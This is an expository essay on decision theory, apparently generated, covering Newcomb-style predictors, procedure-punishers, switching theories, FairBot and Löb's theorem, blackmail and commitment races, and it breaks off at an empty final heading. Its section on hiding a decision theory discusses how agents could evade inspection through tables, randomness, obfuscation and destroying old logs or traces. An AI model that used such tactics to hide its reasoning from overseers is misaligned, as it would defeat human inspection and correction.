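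A TDT agent treats the simulated agent's choice and its own as outputs of the same procedure, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. An evidential agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so it also takes both. The gap would be much larger if box A contained $999,000. A TDT agent would still take only box B, because by its reasoning taking both would leave it with $999,000. Other agents would take both and get $1,999,000.

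Forum writers use the name "anti-Newcomb problem" for a case in which the predictor simulates a particular theory instead of the agent in front of her. What agents earn depends on the theory she simulates:

| Theory simulated | Its followers get | Agents who reason independently of it get |
|---|---|---|
| TDT, FDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

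When the predictor simulates CDT, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty. Every agent then does best by taking both boxes, and CDT agents do no worse than anyone else. This kind of problem therefore disadvantages one-boxing theories, while CDT does poorly in Skalse's version.

Whether a functional agent gains by switching theories beforehand depends on whether the simulated agent has the same chance to switch. If it does, the two will decide alike, so switching to CDT would leave box B empty and the real agent with $1,000. The real agent should therefore keep its current theory. If only the real agent has the chance, it can infer from the offer that it isn't the simulated one. It can then gain $1,000 by arranging to take both boxes.

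The predictor doesn't have to single out one theory. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a functional agent or a causal agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated causal agent always takes both, so for the real agents the expected results are:

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000 \quad \text{(functional, one box)}$$

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 501{,}000 \quad \text{(causal, both boxes)}$$

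A functional agent can't improve on this by taking both boxes, because it would then expect the simulated functional agent to do the same, and would get only $1,000. Individual causal agents earn more than functional agents in this game because functional agents keep box B full half the time. If every agent the predictor might simulate were causal, everyone would get $1,000, so FDT does better than CDT when we compare whole populations.

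### Does randomizing help?

An agent can sometimes protect itself by being unpredictable. Suppose a predictor simulates a follower of decision theory T and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated follower doesn't take. If T recommends one particular box, its followers always find that box empty, and anyone else who can work out T's recommendation gets $100 by taking the other box. If T's followers instead choose by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, the money is equally likely to be in either box, and every agent gets $50 on average.

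*Problematic Problems for TDT* includes a case that defeats this strategy. There are ten boxes, and the agent may take one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times to find out how likely it is to take each box. She puts $1,000,000 in the box it is least likely to take, and if several boxes tie, she uses the one with the lowest number. If the TDT agent takes box *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its chance of winning is

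$$\min(p_1, \ldots, p_{10}) \le \tfrac{1}{10}$$

because the ten probabilities add up to 1. The agent does best by making all ten equal, which gives it an average of $100,000. If it always took the same box it would get nothing, so randomizing does help. But when all the boxes tie, the money is in box 1, and any other agent that works this out gets the full $1,000,000. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's average would fall to $10,000.

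TDT's disadvantage here depends on how the predictor breaks ties. If it broke them at random, no agent could do better than one chance in ten, and TDT agents would do as well as any other. Even then, a random device doesn't guarantee safety, because a predictor can respond to the probabilities an agent uses, not just to a single simulated choice.

A more encouraging result applies to a mathematical version of UDT, in which the agent searches for proofs about what would follow from each of its possible acts. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the agent's act. In any such problem, the agent does at least as well as a given rival if its proof system can prove what the rival chooses and what outcome the rival gets. Some of the losses to rivals therefore come from limits on what an agent can prove. Some version of the agent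 does best in each problem, but no single version does best in all of them, because giving the agent a stronger proof system creates a new agent, for which someone can construct a similar problem.

### Ranking theories by the problems an agent expects

A way to compare decision theories without depending on the choice of test problems would be useful, and dominance is one candidate. An option is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, and a good theory should presumably never recommend a dominated option. Yudkowsky and Soares object that each theory has its own notion of dominance, because theories differ on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates if the prediction stays fixed when the choice changes, but taking one box dominates if the prediction changes too. By the standards of evidential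 decision theory (EDT), even refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility they tend to achieve in practice. That requires some view about which problems arise in practice. If an agent assigns probability *w*ₖ to facing problem *k*, and followers of T average *V*ₖ(T) there, it can score the theory as

$$V(T) = \sum_k w_k V_k(T)$$

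A philosopher who ranks decision theories only by how they do on fair problems gives all other problems zero weight. An agent deciding whether to switch can't do that if it believes it may meet a procedure-punisher. It has to weight problems by how likely it thinks it is to face them, so it may rank the theories differently.

### When does switching pay?

The following example is invented to show how these probabilities affect the decision. An agent follows FDT, here called T, and could switch permanently to CDT. It will face one of two predictors, and it must decide before either of them examines it. With probability 1 − *q*, it will face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. With probability *q*, it will face a procedure-punisher who takes $1,000,000 from followers of T and leaves everyone else alone. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that keeps T can expect $990,000,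 and one that switches can expect $11,000. Overall, it can expect:

$$(1-q) \times 990{,}000 - q \times 1{,}000{,}000 \quad \text{(keep T)}$$

$$(1-q) \times 11{,}000 \quad \text{(switch)}$$

Keeping T is better when

$$(1-q) \times 979{,}000 > q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

which holds when *q* is below 979,000/1,979,000, or about 49.5%. The agent should therefore keep T unless it thinks the punisher is about as likely as Newcomb's predictor. In general, if T is worth *G* more than its rival in the ordinary problem and the punisher takes *L*, the break-even probability is *G*/(*G* + *L*). A larger penalty lowers it quickly. If the punisher took $100 million, the agent should switch once *q* exceeded about 0.97%.

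Some predictors might also punish followers of CDT. Let *r* be the probability of meeting one who takes $1,000,000 from them, which leaves a probability of 1 − *q* − *r* for Newcomb's problem. Keeping T is now better when

$$(1-q-r) \times 979{,}000 > (q-r) \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

If *q* equals *r*, the punishers' effects cancel out and the right-hand side is zero, so the agent should keep T as long as there is any chance of Newcomb's problem. An agent that knows punishers exist but has no idea which theory they punish can reasonably treat *q* and *r* as equal, and so has no reason to switch, however common punishers are.

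This symmetry can fail. A punisher who wants to harm as many agents as possible will target followers of a popular theory. A predictor who wants money will target followers of a theory she can exploit, as the seller in the Adversarial Offer does with CDT. An agent that keeps its theory because it assumes the punishers cancel out could be wrong about predictors' motives.

The example also assumes that the agent must have the same theory whichever predictor it meets. If the agent learned in time that the punisher was coming, it could drop T for that encounter alone. It would then keep the $990,000 in Newcomb's problem and avoid the penalty.

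### An evolutionary test

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares decision theories by simulating agents that reproduce according to how much utility they earn. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the population and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also assigns a random type to 0.1% of the agents. The main competition is between FDT and CDT agents. Topper largely leaves out EDT because of its known problems and unpopularity, so the study provides little evidence about how FDT compares with EDT.

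One of the three games is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of functional agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors (who stand in for causal agents). Before playing, each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type with 90% accuracy. Functional agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as functional. In the first generation they can expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

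Functional agents came to dominate the population. They also did so when Topper randomized the payoffs, and when causal agents greatly outnumbered them at the start, provided there were mutations. Without mutations, causal agents that started with a majority of about nine to one kept it. When the signal was 60% accurate or less, functional agents saw no benefit in cooperating and behaved just like defectors, but at about 65% accuracy they eventually took over.

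In another game, agents face the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The smaller prize is worth 1,000, the larger is worth 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Functional agents leave the smaller prize when they see both, while causal agents take everything. By Topper's formulas, the average results are:

$$0.99 \times 10{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 9{,}910 \quad \text{(functional)}$$

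$$0.01 \times 11{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}100 \quad \text{(causal)}$$

Functional agents took over quickly, even when the population started with only causal agents. They also quickly dominated in three of six further runs with random prizes and random predictor accuracy. The lowest predictor accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar, a functional agent takes both boxes too, so neither theory has an advantage.

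The remaining game asks each player to guess a number between 0 and 100, and rewards guesses close to two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal shares of random guessers, causal agents and functional agents. In the first round, functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and causal agents guess 23.68. Random guessers die out, and the population settles at about 78% functional and 22% causal.

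This result is weak evidence for FDT, because Topper programs causal agents to ignore one another when they estimate the average. Topper acknowledges that this treatment may be shallow. Nothing in CDT prevents an agent from forecasting what other causal agents will guess. If *g* were the guess of everyone who wasn't guessing at random, an accurate forecast would give

$$g = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 50 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,g\right)$$

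so *g* = 20. Causal and functional agents could both reach this answer, and neither would then have an advantage.

The other results follow more directly from the theories, but they also depend on the choice of games. In the transparent-box game, the formulas already determine which type earns more, and reproduction turns the higher earnings into a larger population. The prisoner's dilemma gives an advantage to anyone who cooperates with functional agents and defects against everyone else, however they arrive at that policy. It also includes no agents that send the functional signal and then defect. None of the games has a predictor that punishes FDT or simulates a named theory.

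A small change to the Newcomb game would reverse its result. Suppose the predictor puts the larger prize in an opaque box if a randomly chosen member of the population would take only that box. If half the population is functional, functional agents average 5,000 and causal agents average 6,000. With a functional share of *f*, the averages are 10,000*f* and 10,000*f* + 1,000, so causal agents always do better and their share keeps growing. Once the functional share falls below 10%, functional agents do better by taking both boxes too, and everyone gets 1,000. Selection favors CDT at every step until then, but it makes the whole population poorer.

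Topper argues that the original games are more realistic, because people can partly read one another's intentions and treat trustworthy people better. That may well be true of many human dealings, and it is a reason to give those games more weight. Someone who expected other kinds of predictor would have to weight the games differently.

### Why a reason to switch does not refute a theory

In the invented example, suppose the agent thinks it has a 60% chance of meeting the punisher of T. Its expected value is −$204,000 if it keeps T and $4,400 if it switches, so it should switch. If it then faces Newcomb's problem, it can expect $11,000 instead of the $990,000 it could have expected with T. The advice to switch was still sound, but the punisher didn't make T's advice about Newcomb's problem any worse.

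The punisher gives the agent a reason to switch, but she doesn't show that T's advice is wrong, because she takes the same $1,000,000 from a follower of T whatever the follower does. Subtracting the same amount from every option leaves the differences between them unchanged, and a decision theory ranks options by those differences. A reason *not* to switch doesn't support T's advice either. If the chance of meeting the punisher were only 10%, the agent should keep T, but a causal theorist could agree and still think that taking one box is a mistake.

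A reason to switch is more relevant to a theory's advice when the benefit comes from choosing differently. One way to check is to ask whether the agent could have gained as much by keeping its theory and binding itself to a particular choice. A causal agent that expects Newcomb's problem could do this by binding itself to take one box. Critics of CDT can therefore trace its loss to its advice about that choice, though causal theorists still defend the advice. No such commitment would help a follower of T against the punisher. In the anti-Newcomb problem, a functional agent that binds itself to take both boxes gains $1,000 if the simulated agent can't make the same commitment, but loses $999,000 if it can.

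## Would hiding or imitating a decision theory be enough?

An agent that escapes a procedure-punisher by giving up its theory T also loses any advantage T gives it against everyone else. It would do better to keep making the choices T recommends without being recognized as a follower of T. Whether it can depends on how the punisher identifies followers of T.

### What does the punisher check?

A punisher could use any of these tests:

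- A code test compares the agent's program with a known copy of T.
- A reasoning test examines the steps by which the agent reaches its choice.
- A pattern test ignores how the agent works and compares what it would choose, in every problem it could face, with what T recommends.

The being with the alphabetical boxes uses a reasoning test. In Yudkowsky's example, it accepts a program that maximizes expected utility except during one hour, so it evidently examines only the reasoning behind this one choice.

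Suppose an agent prepares for a punisher by running T on every problem it could face and recording the answers in a table. It then deletes T and looks up each choice in the table. A code test finds nothing that resembles T, and a reasoning test finds only table lookups. A pattern test still detects the agent, because it makes every choice T would have made.

It is debatable whether this agent has stopped following T. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the formula for evidential decision theory (EDT) can be read as a constraint on how to value options, as advice about what an agent should know and imagine, or as an algorithm to carry out step by step. An agent with a table doesn't carry out T's algorithm, but it always chooses the option T recommends. If a decision theory is just a rule about which option to choose, the agent hasn't abandoned T, and its wish to escape the punisher is no criticism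 of what T recommends.

An agent using the table also keeps most of the payoffs it would get from other predictors by following T. Newcomb's predictor fills the box for an agent whose table lists "one box", just as she does for one that works out the answer. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) could still cooperate with a former follower that now uses a table. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who does no arithmetic but writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends on the calculator's output, and a table copied from FDT's answers depends on FDT in the same way. Topper also observes that two agents' actions can be correlated without a shared decision function if one agent bases its decision on the other's function.

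Yudkowsky argues that evidential agents, like causal ones, would choose to imitate a follower of his theory on a large class of problems. In his example, Elan is an evidential agent who cares only about outcomes. He is deciding whether to become Gloria, who follows Yudkowsky's theory, or Reena, a causal agent who has resolved to choose as Gloria would. Elan values the two equally because they make the same choices and get the same results. But if he expected a punisher with a copy of Gloria's code, he should prefer to become Reena.

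A pattern test is harder to escape, because the agent must give up at least one of T's choices. If the punisher requires a perfect match, this costs almost nothing. The agent could resolve to take $1 instead of $2 in some problem that it has one chance in a million of facing. A punisher who wants to catch such agents has to tolerate some differences, and can test only a sample of problems. (By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no general method can decide for every program whether it always gives the same answers as T.)

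She would learn most from problems where T disagrees with its rivals. If she tests only whether an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, she punishes everyone who would, whatever theory they follow. An agent can then escape only by becoming a two-boxer, so it has to weigh her penalty against what one-boxing would earn.

### A program with an unused branch

In a 2023 exchange on the LessWrong forum, one participant claimed they could exploit followers of FDT by punishing them for using it. They distinguished the decision to use FDT from the decision to find a strategy with its help, and proposed to punish only the first. They advised agents against visibly committing to any one decision theory for every situation.

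Another participant asked whether a program uses FDT if it also contains a causal decision theory (CDT) branch that never runs. The program checks a condition that is always true, then calls FDT if the condition holds and CDT if it doesn't.

The answer depends on the test:

| What the agent becomes | Code test | Reasoning test | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of T's answers | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
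| A program that always calls T | Misses it if the test requires identical code | Detects it | Detects it |
| A rival theory | Misses it | Misses it | Detects nothing if the choices differ enough |

The same participant argued that an agent can't avoid commitment by declining to announce a theory, because it already runs some procedure. It could hide that procedure by adding randomness, making its workings extremely intricate, or exposing a readable part only in certain problems. An agent that hadn't yet adopted FDT, and foresaw being punished for adopting it, could leave its old procedure in charge and act on FDT's answers. But somebody could just as well enjoy punishing agents that keep a needless wrapper around FDT.

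This is a good reply to the claim that avoiding a commitment solves the problem. It also shows how hard it is to separate using FDT from taking its advice. If a punisher spared agents that get FDT's answers from an outside adviser, followers of FDT could escape punishment by having an adviser do the calculation. The advice against *visible* commitment still holds, since an agent can run a procedure without letting everyone inspect it.

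### Switching before or after the inspection

An agent that decides to switch must also do so in time. The punisher may inspect the agent before or after the switch, and she may punish it for the theory it started with or the one it uses when it chooses. If she inspects it before the switch but cares about the theory it will use later, she has to predict whether it will switch.

| She inspects | She punishes | Does switching help? | Do CDT and FDT agree? |
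|---|---|---|---|
| After the switch | The theory in use at the choice | Yes | Yes, both recommend switching |
| After the switch | The original theory | No | Yes, neither recommends switching |
| Before the switch | The original theory | No | Yes, neither recommends switching |
| Before the switch | The theory she expects to be in use at the choice | Agents that would switch usually escape | No, only FDT recommends switching |

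The table assumes that switching has a small disadvantage and no benefit beyond possibly avoiding punishment. When the predictor punishes the original theory, even a functional agent sees no point in switching, because the punishment depends on which function the agent started with, and no output of that function would change that.

The disagreement arises when she acts on a forecast. Suppose she is 99% accurate and takes $1,000,000 from every agent she expects to be using T at the time of its choice, and that switching costs $1,000. A functional agent that follows T calculates these expected losses:

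$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 \quad \text{(keep T)}$$

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000 \quad \text{(switch)}$$

An FDT agent therefore switches. An evidential agent would also switch, provided it hadn't yet learned whether the predictor was going to punish it. A causal agent treats her forecast as fixed, so it sees only the $1,000 cost and doesn't switch, much as in Retro Blackmail. FDT agents can therefore escape a punisher of this kind who targets their theory, but CDT agents can't.

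This difference matters less if the agent doesn't know when she inspects it. If she punishes the agent for the theory it uses when it chooses, and there is a probability *s* that she hasn't looked yet, a causal agent expects switching to save it *s* × $1,000,000. It switches whenever *s* is above 0.1%, so the theories disagree only if the agent is almost certain that she has already looked.

An agent that can't change its original theory may still be able to destroy the evidence of it, though concealment has its own drawbacks. A punisher who relies on old logs or traces in the current program can't identify the original theory once those are gone.

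### What an unreadable agent gives up

An agent that hides its workings hides them from everyone, including those who would reward it for what they found. A driver who can't read a hitchhiker has to rely on how often hitchhikers pay in general. If she stops only when the chance of payment is better than one in five, she may leave an honest hitchhiker to die because too few others pay.

Computer programs provide a more exact example. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's source code before choosing a move. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is called a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

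Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, applies it to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between an agent and its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program called IsMeBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. A punisher who looks for an exact copy of T has the same weakness.

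A program called FairBot does better. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, provided the maximum length is large enough. One might expect both searches to fail, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other. Critch says that he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked.

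The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let □*p* mean that *p* is provable in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the system can prove that *p* would be true if it were provable, then it can prove *p* itself:

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box p \to p, \text{ then } \vdash p$$

Let *p* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If *p* has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *p*. Each copy finds the proof and cooperates.

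The theorem itself rests on a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then *p*". Its proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then *p*" is provable too.
2. The system can check the proof of ψ, so it can also prove that ψ is provable. Combining these results, it can prove *p*.
3. By the theorem's assumption, if *p* is provable, then *p* is true.
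4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if ψ is provable, then *p*. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ is provable, *p* follows.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to a version of FairBot that can use proofs of any length. Real programs have to stop searching eventually, but Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two FairBots cooperate whenever the limit is high enough. Under certain technical conditions, the result extends to any two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof that the other will, even if their code is quite different.

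An unreadable agent can't benefit from this. FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate, and so defects:

| FairBot's opponent | FairBot | The opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Provably cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| Cooperates but is unreadable | Defects | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 |

An unreadable agent can do no better than defect, which earns it 1 point less per game than a readable cooperator gets. Suppose a point is worth $1,000 and a follower of T expects to play 100 games against FairBot. Staying unreadable would then cost it $100,000. If a punisher would take $1,000,000 from it on seeing its code, hiding is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the punisher is above 10%.

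Causal agents also have reason to make their programs readable. A causal theorist might object that when two FairBots are about to print their moves in separate rooms, one could print "defect" and get 3. Critch replies that no program can get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. A causal agent that chooses its program before the opponent reads it can accept this and submit FairBot, because its choice of program then affects what the opponent does.

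An agent might also reveal only part of its code. FairBot needs a proof of the agent's move, not a full account of how the agent makes decisions, so the agent could use a short, readable program for this game and keep the rest of its code private, as long as FairBot can verify that the short program controls the move. Newcomb's predictor and the hitchhiker's driver also need to know only one choice. A procedure-punisher, however, needs to know the theory behind the choice.

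This won't satisfy every partner. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) favors PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent would treat a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. To get PrudentBot to cooperate, an agent has to reveal how it would play against a program that always defects, which gives a punisher more evidence about the agent's decision theory.

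Concealment can also reveal which theory an agent follows. If a punisher targets only followers of T, followers of other theories lose nothing by showing her their code. If they all do so, only followers of T remain hidden, and she can punish everyone whose code she can't read. Hiding protects an agent only if enough followers of other theories have their own reasons to keep their code private.

### Punishing agents for switching

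An agent that successfully hides or replaces T could still meet a predictor that punishes agents for doing so. The forum essay *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes this kind of limit as "no free lunch" and warns that a theory designed to do best on one class of problems may do less well on another.

Before switching, an agent has to weigh these predictors against those that punish T, just as it would weigh predictors that punish different theories. Another predictor could punish agents for hiding their code, and another could punish them for considering a switch and deciding against it. No response is safe from all of them, but the agent can still compare how likely it is to face each one.

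Predictors that punish switching need to know an agent's history, which might make them rarer, but the test can be simple. Some ordinary software already refuses to run a program if anyone has altered it since its publisher signed it. An agent that had rewritten itself could fail such a check even if nobody cared which decision theory it used.

CDT and FDT can disagree about these predictors too. Suppose a predictor has already forecast whether an agent will switch decision theories, and will fine the agent if she expects a switch. An FDT agent counts the likely fine as a cost of switching, so it may not switch. A CDT agent treats the fine as already settled, so it will switch for even a small benefit.

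A theory that never recommends switching is safe from predictors of this kind, but may still be terrible. Yudkowsky remarks that an agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option would never replace its decision theory, because no other theory's name comes before "alphabetical".

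## Should an agent give in to a threat aimed at its decision theory?

Someone who recognizes an agent as a follower of T may first let it choose between abandoning T and being punished for keeping it. How the agent should respond depends on why she is threatening it. A strategic punisher makes threats because she expects agents to comply. Carrying out a threat would make her worse off, so she leaves an agent alone if she expects it to refuse. A sincere punisher values the harm itself and threatens the agent however she expects it to respond. Being disposed to refuse therefore deters strategic punishers but not sincere ones.

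### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) with the case of mechanical blackmail, a simple model of a strategic threat. A blackmailer has a program that would publish information incriminating both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she predicts perfectly, and the agent has just received her blackmail letter.

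A causal agent pays because the program is already running, so paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000. An evidential agent also pays, because refusing would now be evidence of the larger loss. The blackmailer can foresee this and so sends the letter to both, but never to an agent that would refuse. A causal or evidential agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $1,000 beforehand on a binding commitment to refuse.

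A functional agent needs no such commitment. It refuses, because it imagines the blackmailer's prediction changing along with its own answer.

If the blackmailer sometimes threatens refusers by mistake, a functional agent still refuses as long as the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent pays when the rate is 0.011%, which doesn't fit their own figures because refusers would then lose only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which would make the average loss $1,100.

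In general, suppose the blackmailer demands *D*, threatens a harm of *H*, and wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay with probability *e*. An agent who pays loses *D*, while one who refuses loses *e* × *H* on average, so refusing is better when *e* is below *D*/*H*. An FDT agent is therefore more willing to give in to small demands. Schwarz called it insane to refuse a blackmailer $1 when the alternative is ruin. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when fewer than one refuser in a million would be threatened anyway. Few real blackmailers could be that accurate, so in practice FDT would often recommend paying, as Schwarz thinks it should.

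The ratio is much higher in counterfactual blackmail, an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein. It has the same virus and sums as their Retro Blackmail, but the researcher's forecast depends on the agent's present policy rather than its old code. She demands $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million, so the threshold is two-thirds. A functional agent should therefore refuse even if half of all refusers would face the virus by mistake.

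A causal agent pays once the virus is out, unless it follows the version of causal decision theory in which agents choose whole policies. In a sense, such an agent acts as though it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's forecast.

### "Abandon your theory or be harmed"

When the demand is to abandon T, the price of complying is whatever the agent would have gained by keeping it. Suppose T would earn the agent $50,000 more than the best alternative, and the threatened harm is $1,000,000. The agent is certain to meet one of three adversaries, who predicts it perfectly and warns it before acting. Its losses are:

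| Adversary | Agent yields when threatened | Agent refuses | Agent switches in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic punisher | $50,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Sincere punisher who spares agents that give up T | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Sincere punisher who harms anyone who has ever followed T | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |

The agent should refuse to give in to the strategic punisher, because that punisher would not have threatened an agent it expected to refuse. It should give in to a sincere punisher who spares former followers of T. A follower of FDT can agree, because refusing would not have prevented the sincere punisher's threat. If the sincere punisher harms former followers too, giving up T only adds to the agent's loss.

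Switching in advance costs the same as yielding when threatened here only because the agent is certain to meet the adversary. If the agent had a 10% chance of meeting the sincere punisher who spares former followers, yielding when threatened would cost $5,000 on average, but switching in advance would still cost $50,000. The agent should switch early only if it might get no warning or be unable to switch in time.

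A causal agent yields to a strategic punisher once she has threatened it, so it attracts such threats unless it binds itself beforehand. Yielding may not stop the threats, because she can then demand that the agent abandon its new theory too. An agent could also make itself unable to respond to threats, as the man in Parfit's robber case does by taking a drug, but a sincere punisher would harm it anyway.

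### Threats by proxy

If agents refuse strategic punishers but yield to sincere ones, a strategic punisher has a reason to become sincere. In the 2023 LessWrong exchange about punishing followers of FDT, the critic proposed that an adversary could rewrite its own values so that it wanted to make functional decision theorists look stupid as an end in itself. It could then blackmail them without risk, because if they refused to give in, it would still have the satisfaction of harming them.

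FDT's defenders call this a threat by proxy and say that agents should ignore it. Suppose the adversary originally wanted money and rewrote itself because it expected functional agents to pay the new version. If it can foresee that functional agents will refuse anyone who has rewritten themselves for this reason, it has no reason to do so. A participant in the discussion of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes the same point about an agent that turns itself into a "rock" that can't negotiate. The participant argues that refusing the rock's offer punishes the original agent for deciding to become a rock.

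The critic answered that an adversary can do it anyway, and claimed to have done so while negotiating with a self-described follower of FDT. A defender replied that saying one will do it anyway, in the hope that the agent yields, is very different from doing it. Both have a point. If the adversary rewrites itself only when it expects the agent to yield, a policy of refusal prevents the threat. If it would rewrite itself regardless, such a policy has no deterrent effect, and for the agent's purposes the adversary is no different from one that always had those values. FDT then recommends yielding if that would avert the harm. "Ignore threats by proxy" is therefore good advice only when the adversary's decision to change depended on its prediction of the agent's response.

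An agent will find it hard to tell whether an adversary rewrote itself to hate the decision theory T in order to profit from threats. The adversary's lack of regret about carrying out the threat wouldn't settle this, because such a rewrite would remove the regret. The agent needs evidence about how the adversary came to have its values. An adversary that hated T before it knew of any way to profit from T's followers is probably sincere, as is one that also harms followers who can't respond to demands. An adversary that acquired the hatred shortly before making a demand is more suspect.

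An agent can also ask whether the adversary would act the same way if nobody ever gave in. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because nobody sent it to make drivers swerve. A borrower should take a warning of repossession seriously, because the lender would repossess the house to get its money back even if warnings never persuaded anyone to pay.

Adversaries can hide their origins, but this works less well if many of them do it. The participant who discussed rocks points out that if most rocks were once agents trying to extract an unfair deal, other agents will suspect and refuse every rock. This protects them from disguised threats, but they will also sometimes refuse a sincere adversary and suffer for it.

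Suppose the agent can't tell the two kinds of adversary apart, and for every sincere one there are *n* others that would rewrite themselves if they expected payment. Each demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of harm. If the agent always pays, it loses (*n* + 1) × $1,000. If it always refuses, only the sincere adversary threatens it, and it loses $1,000,000. Refusing is better only when *n* is above 999.

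The agent can do much better by refusing occasionally. Suppose it pays 99.8% of the time, using a random device that nobody can predict, and that carrying out the threat costs the adversary $1,000,000 by its original values, as in mechanical blackmail. An adversary considering whether to rewrite itself would then expect:

$$0.998 \times 1{,}000 - 0.002 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = -1{,}002$$

It expects to lose by making the threat, so it doesn't rewrite itself. The agent's expected loss to the sincere adversary is:

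$$0.998 \times 1{,}000 + 0.002 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}998$$

When *n* is at least 2, this policy is better than always paying. But to choose the right probability, the agent must know roughly what the threat would cost the adversary. It must also accept ruin on the rare occasions when its device selects refusal.

### Commitment races

A policy of refusal works only if the adversary learns about it before deciding whether to threaten. The adversary can likewise commit to carrying out its threat before it learns how the agent will respond. Each side wants the other to treat its commitment as fixed and adapt to it.

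In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care who created the situation they face. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash.

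Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows about the other when it commits, rather than on which agent commits earlier. An agent that works out the other's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, even if the two never meet. This gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought very much. The two would do better collectively if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

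Adopting an updateless theory makes the problem worse, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent that rushes into this may make commitments based on beliefs it would soon have corrected. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and says he is now glad he couldn't commit to anything then.

Commitments can clash even if both agents only mean to defend themselves. In one example, two artificial agents each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained.

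These standards can differ a lot. Suppose agents A and B are dividing $100, but B can't receive more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each agent could get, which is $100 for A and $50 for B, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, they demand $116.67 between them. Each then regards the other as a bully and carries out its punishment.

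Kokotajlo argues that such clashes may not be rare among programs, even though people seldom ruin themselves to carry out threats. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by altering its code. He adds that costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority can stop them. He holds these views tentatively and isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. The argument is convincing for agents that can bind themselves quickly and read one another accurately, but much less so for agents that have to build credibility slowly.

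### Proposed remedies

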